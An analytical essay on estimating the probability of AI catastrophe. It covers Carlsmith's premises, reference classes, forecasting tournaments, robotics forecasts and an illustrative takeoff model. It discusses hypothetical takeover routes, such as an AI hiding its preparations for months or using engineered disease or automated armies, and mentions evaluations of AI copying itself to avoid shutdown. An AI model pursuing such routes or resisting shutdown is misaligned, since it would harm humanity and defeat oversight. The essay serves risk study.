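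The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho suggest starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those AIs could build molecular machines within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too.

This is lower-bound reasoning, as used in engineering, and it works in only one direction. If the analysis showed that a billion experts would need 50 years, a superintelligence might still find a quicker route. But anyone who expected it to take two years would have to explain which of the experts' delays it could avoid.

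## Putting probabilities on capabilities that do not exist

Physics can show that a machine would work if built, but a government deciding how much to spend preparing for it also needs to know how likely it is to be built and to do serious harm. There are no past cases to count, so analysts break the question into parts, look for comparable events, or ask people who forecast well. Their estimates of the danger from AI range from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty.

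### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole sequence happens by 2070.

| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
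| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a version that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a flawed one that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

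0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounded this to 5% in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate steps.

None of the six steps mentions robots, factories or new weapons, but the fifth depends heavily on them. Carlsmith lists "rapid and precise manufacturing" and advanced weaponry among the ways an AI might gain power, and he points out that developing them could require laboratories, workers and physical experiments. He doesn't separately estimate how likely an AI is to develop them. Someone who thinks molecular machines are impossible and someone who expects them within a year of superintelligence could therefore both assign the fifth step 40%, for different reasons.

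Splitting the fifth step would expose the difference. Suppose an AI that had got that far had a 25% chance of winning with existing technology and, if that failed, a 20% chance of winning with something new. The two combine to give Carlsmith's figure:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40.

Without the new technology, the probability of the step falls to 25% and the total risk to 3.2%. In this made-up case, technology that doesn't exist yet accounts for more than a third of the risk.

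Estimates built from a long chain of steps tend to come out too low, because people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened and so make the later ones too unlikely. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%. Carlsmith checked his six-step estimate by rewriting the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this does little to rule out bias, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

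His numbers are also unstable. Low and high guesses for each step give totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that causes a catastrophe without following all six steps. The total leaves out harm by people using obedient AI, the danger Nielsen stresses.

### Arguments with several routes

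Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning that every step has to happen. In a disjunctive argument, any one of several routes is enough, so each extra route raises the total. Suppose an AI could take control through engineered disease, an automated army or molecular machines, and each had a 10% chance of working. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

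The chance that at least one route works is lower if all three depend on the same condition. For example, they might all require the AI to prepare for months without anyone noticing. If it had a 20% chance of managing that, and each route then independently had a 50% chance of working, each would still have a 10% chance overall. But the chance of at least one working would be 0.20 × (1 − 0.5³), or 17.5%.

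Most arguments about AI takeover combine steps that must all happen with alternative routes, any one of which would be enough. Carlsmith's fifth step, for example, is a single required step that contains many possible routes to power. A writer can lower the total probability by adding steps or raise it by adding routes, so it helps to check whether each addition is a separate uncertainty or repeats one already counted.

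### Choosing what to compare AI with

A forecaster can ask how often similar things have happened instead of working through the steps. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. The starting estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which sets one uses and how one combines them.

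| AI compared with | What the figure measures | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new and much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
| A threatening invention | Chance that it causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Today's AI systems | Chance that one kills everyone | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

Someone who thinks of humans arriving among the mammoths starts with a number more than 1,200 times higher than someone who thinks of asteroids.

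The answer can change a great deal even within one comparison. For inventions, Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical rule. If *n* threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one will is

0.5 / (*n* + 1).

This method gives 0.6% with 81 inventions, and 6.25% if an analyst sorts the same history into seven broad categories. Both are very close to the lowest and highest figures that Freitas-Groff reports for inventions, so the way analysts count probably explains much of the spread. The count also could not have included an extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

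Freitas-Groff also estimates what share of humanity's present resources AI would end up controlling. The estimates run from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%, far above those for extinction. An average share is hard to interpret because 20% could mean that AI is sure to control a fifth of those resources, or that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling all of them, and only the second would be a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, and at least one of its averages must be a mistake because it is lower than the smallest number it averages.

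Critics complain that such exercises turn into "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison it likes. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which ones they would need to accept to reach a high or low estimate.

For physical technology, the method works best when past cases faced the same practical problems. Denain and Rivière applied wartime growth rates to an assumed output of 200,000 humanoid robots a year at the end of 2027, and got 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. When they looked at factories and gears instead, they found 5 to 10 million plausible. These estimates differ by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the gaps in the table. Molecular machines have no such precedent, because no one has scaled up an industry that places single atoms.

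### What forecasters said in 2022

Another approach is to ask people with a good forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who have done well at predicting events over a year or two, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI and disease. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then debated within their own group, and later joined mixed groups and forecast again. The institute paid bonuses for persuading others.

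The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Few people changed their minds, even though there were financial incentives.

The experts were probably more worried than most of their colleagues. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out. But a more typical sample of experts may know less about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who know least about safety research are also the least concerned. This may be because studying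 the arguments persuades people, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

The wording of the question may affect estimates even more. In a related survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. An institute employee thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, but didn't say how much less. A drop of only a thousandfold would still turn an estimate of 0.38% into about 1 in 260,000.

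Estimates that people offer in interviews are even harder to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10–20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that many such estimates are undated and based on different definitions of "doom".

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute then tried to find out why people disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

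The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI risk.

Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse in population or output lasting at least a million years. An AI that ruled a large and productive human population forever would not count, so the figures leave out part of what Bostrom's definition covers.

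The groups were much closer on the distant future. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. But Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

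Much of the dispute is therefore about pace, and for some sceptics it is also about the physical world. These sceptics argued that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones, and that many odd jobs would still require people. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

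Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would reduce the disagreement between the groups. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

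Even a good indicator usually changes an estimate only slightly. Suppose a worried participant whose estimate is 25% sees a one-in-five chance of reassuring news that would lower it to 6.2%. More likely, the news would not come, and the estimate would rise only to 29.7%. The sceptics' most useful questions were often about lethal technology, while the concerned group's were often about research on controlling AI. An impressive new weapon might therefore alarm the sceptics but be largely what the concerned group already expected.

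### How the forecasts have fared

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' probabilities with the AI progress that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
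| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about physical technologies, overestimating their progress. The median superforecaster expected plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 320,000 tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the plants removed only 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost much more than either group predicted.

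That pattern fits the view that software advances faster than physical technology, but two climate technologies are a small sample, and both depend on subsidies. Still, the pattern suggests that someone who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics shouldn't automatically shorten every forecast about machinery.

Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to how worried forecasters were about the long term, so the results can't show whose view of extinction to trust. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends.

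The institute has run a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes responses from 277 experts, collected that August and September. They gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

In spring 2026, the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human about three and a half hours. The paper reports that a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. The experts' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050. Their definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so the forecast does not cover when machines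 could run a factory.

The panel's questions can also mislead. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute revised its first report after critics found a mistake in how it presented one result. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid, which is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. A forecaster might expect 30% of panelists to choose "rapid" while being nearly sure that most would choose something else.

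Conditional questions avoid some of these problems. In a pilot, METR (2025) and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI sped up AI research in various ways. Readers can then estimate for themselves how likely the condition is.

### Early signs from robots

Epoch AI has worked with Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, on a series of robotics questions that will have answers within a few years. The estimates below are from December 2026, except the one for building a computer, which is from June.

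| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When will robots be able to build a personal computer on their own? | August 2030 | 19 |
| When will robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| Will an army deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in a war zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
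| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |

Forecasts on such questions can change quickly. In October 2025, forecasters gave a 42% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, the figure on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* had risen to 74%.

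Those estimates come from small groups, and the wide range on an older Metaculus question shows how unsure people are. In October 2025, forecasters there expected a reliable household robot in August 2032 but thought any date from 2029 to 2038 quite possible. Extending trends is no safer. Denain and Rivière calculate that doing so would give 75 million humanoids in 2031, but they call this projection much more speculative than the ones for other robots.

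An indicator is most useful when its probability differs between rival views. Suppose someone is split evenly between a fast view of robotics, with an 80% chance that robots will build a house by 2032, and a slow view, with a 30% chance. If robots build one by then, this person's confidence in the fast view should rise from 50% to 73%, since 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) ≈ 0.73. If they don't, it should fall to 22%. The website's questions can help people choose between such views of automated industry, but they provide almost no evidence about molecular machines, which might never involve a humanoid robot.

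### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Analysts often multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to nearly ten million expected deaths. Several sceptics in the institute's study called the risk worryingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying.

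For much smaller probabilities, the multiplication gives strange results. If the particle accelerator disaster that Bostrom mentions had a one in a trillion chance of happening, the expected loss would be less than a hundredth of a life counting only people alive today, but 10,000 lives counting 10¹⁶ people who might live in the future. The probability is the same in both calculations, and nobody could tell it from one in a quadrillion.

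Pascal's mugging is philosophers' extreme example of acting on a small probability. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to hurt an enormous number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can always name enough victims to make paying look sensible. One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, though any cut-off is arbitrary. Another is to act on a small probability only when evidence supports it, such as a tested calculation or a record of similar events.

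Freitas-Groff argues that AI risk as a whole is not a case of Pascal's mugging, because ordinary comparisons give it a substantial probability. That seems right, but it doesn't extend to every AI scenario. Anyone seeking funding to prepare for a particular hypothetical machine still has to show that this machine accounts for a meaningful share of the total probability.

### Who gains from speculation

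Some critics think the exercise serves the people who do it. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that talk of superintelligence draws on science fiction and spreads with the help of institutes close to the AI industry, which gains from making its products seem momentous. Grba accuses Bostrom of treating superintelligence as obviously possible without explaining how it would arise, and complains that researchers in the field prefer imagined AI disasters to well-documented dangers.

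*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) makes the more limited argument that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they hold different beliefs about history and technological change, which technical expertise can't settle. One of its examples is the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and went on to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Forecasts that extend a doubling time for robots or factories could be wrong in the same way.

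Fisher and Severini also report accusations of self-interest from both directions. The investor Marc Andreessen says some AI bosses talk up the danger to get rules that keep out competitors. But a company that wants no rules would gain from playing the danger down, so we can't tell from motives alone which forecasts are wrong. Motives are a better reason to check who did the forecasting. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith, paid for the study of sceptics and concerned experts, and helped choose the concerned group. Carlsmith warns that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for worrying about AI.

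A forecast can also change what happens. Fisher and Severini point out that believing in transformative AI creates pressure to get it first. Binder's estimate that a two-year lead would bring four times the output could persuade a government to race, even if Binder meant it as a warning.

### An example with three takeoff speeds

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose an analyst gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, a slow one 50% and no takeoff 30%. An AI that tried to take permanent control would succeed 60% of the time after a fast takeoff, 20% after a slow one and 3% with none. The chance that a capable AI would try at all is 25%. The total risk is then

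0.25 × (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.03) ≈ 5.7%.

The analyst can now change one input at a time to see how much the total changes. When she changes the probability of a fast takeoff, she divides the remaining probability between the other two speeds in the same proportions as before.

| Input | Range tried | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an AI tries to take control | 5% to 50% | 1.1% to 11.5% |
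| Chance of a fast takeoff | 5% to 50% | 4.0% to 9.2% |
| Success after a slow takeoff | 5% to 40% | 3.9% to 8.2% |
| Success after a fast takeoff | 30% to 90% | 4.2% to 7.2% |
| Success with no takeoff | 0% to 10% | 5.5% to 6.3% |

The probability that an AI would try has the biggest influence on the estimate because it multiplies everything else, and it has nothing to do with physical technology. The example uses the same probability at every takeoff speed, although a slow takeoff would give people more time to notice and correct an AI with bad goals.

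Among the physical inputs, the chance of a fast takeoff affects the total most. If an analyst were certain that an AI would try to take control, the total would be 23%, and varying the chance of a fast takeoff would move it between 16% and 37%.
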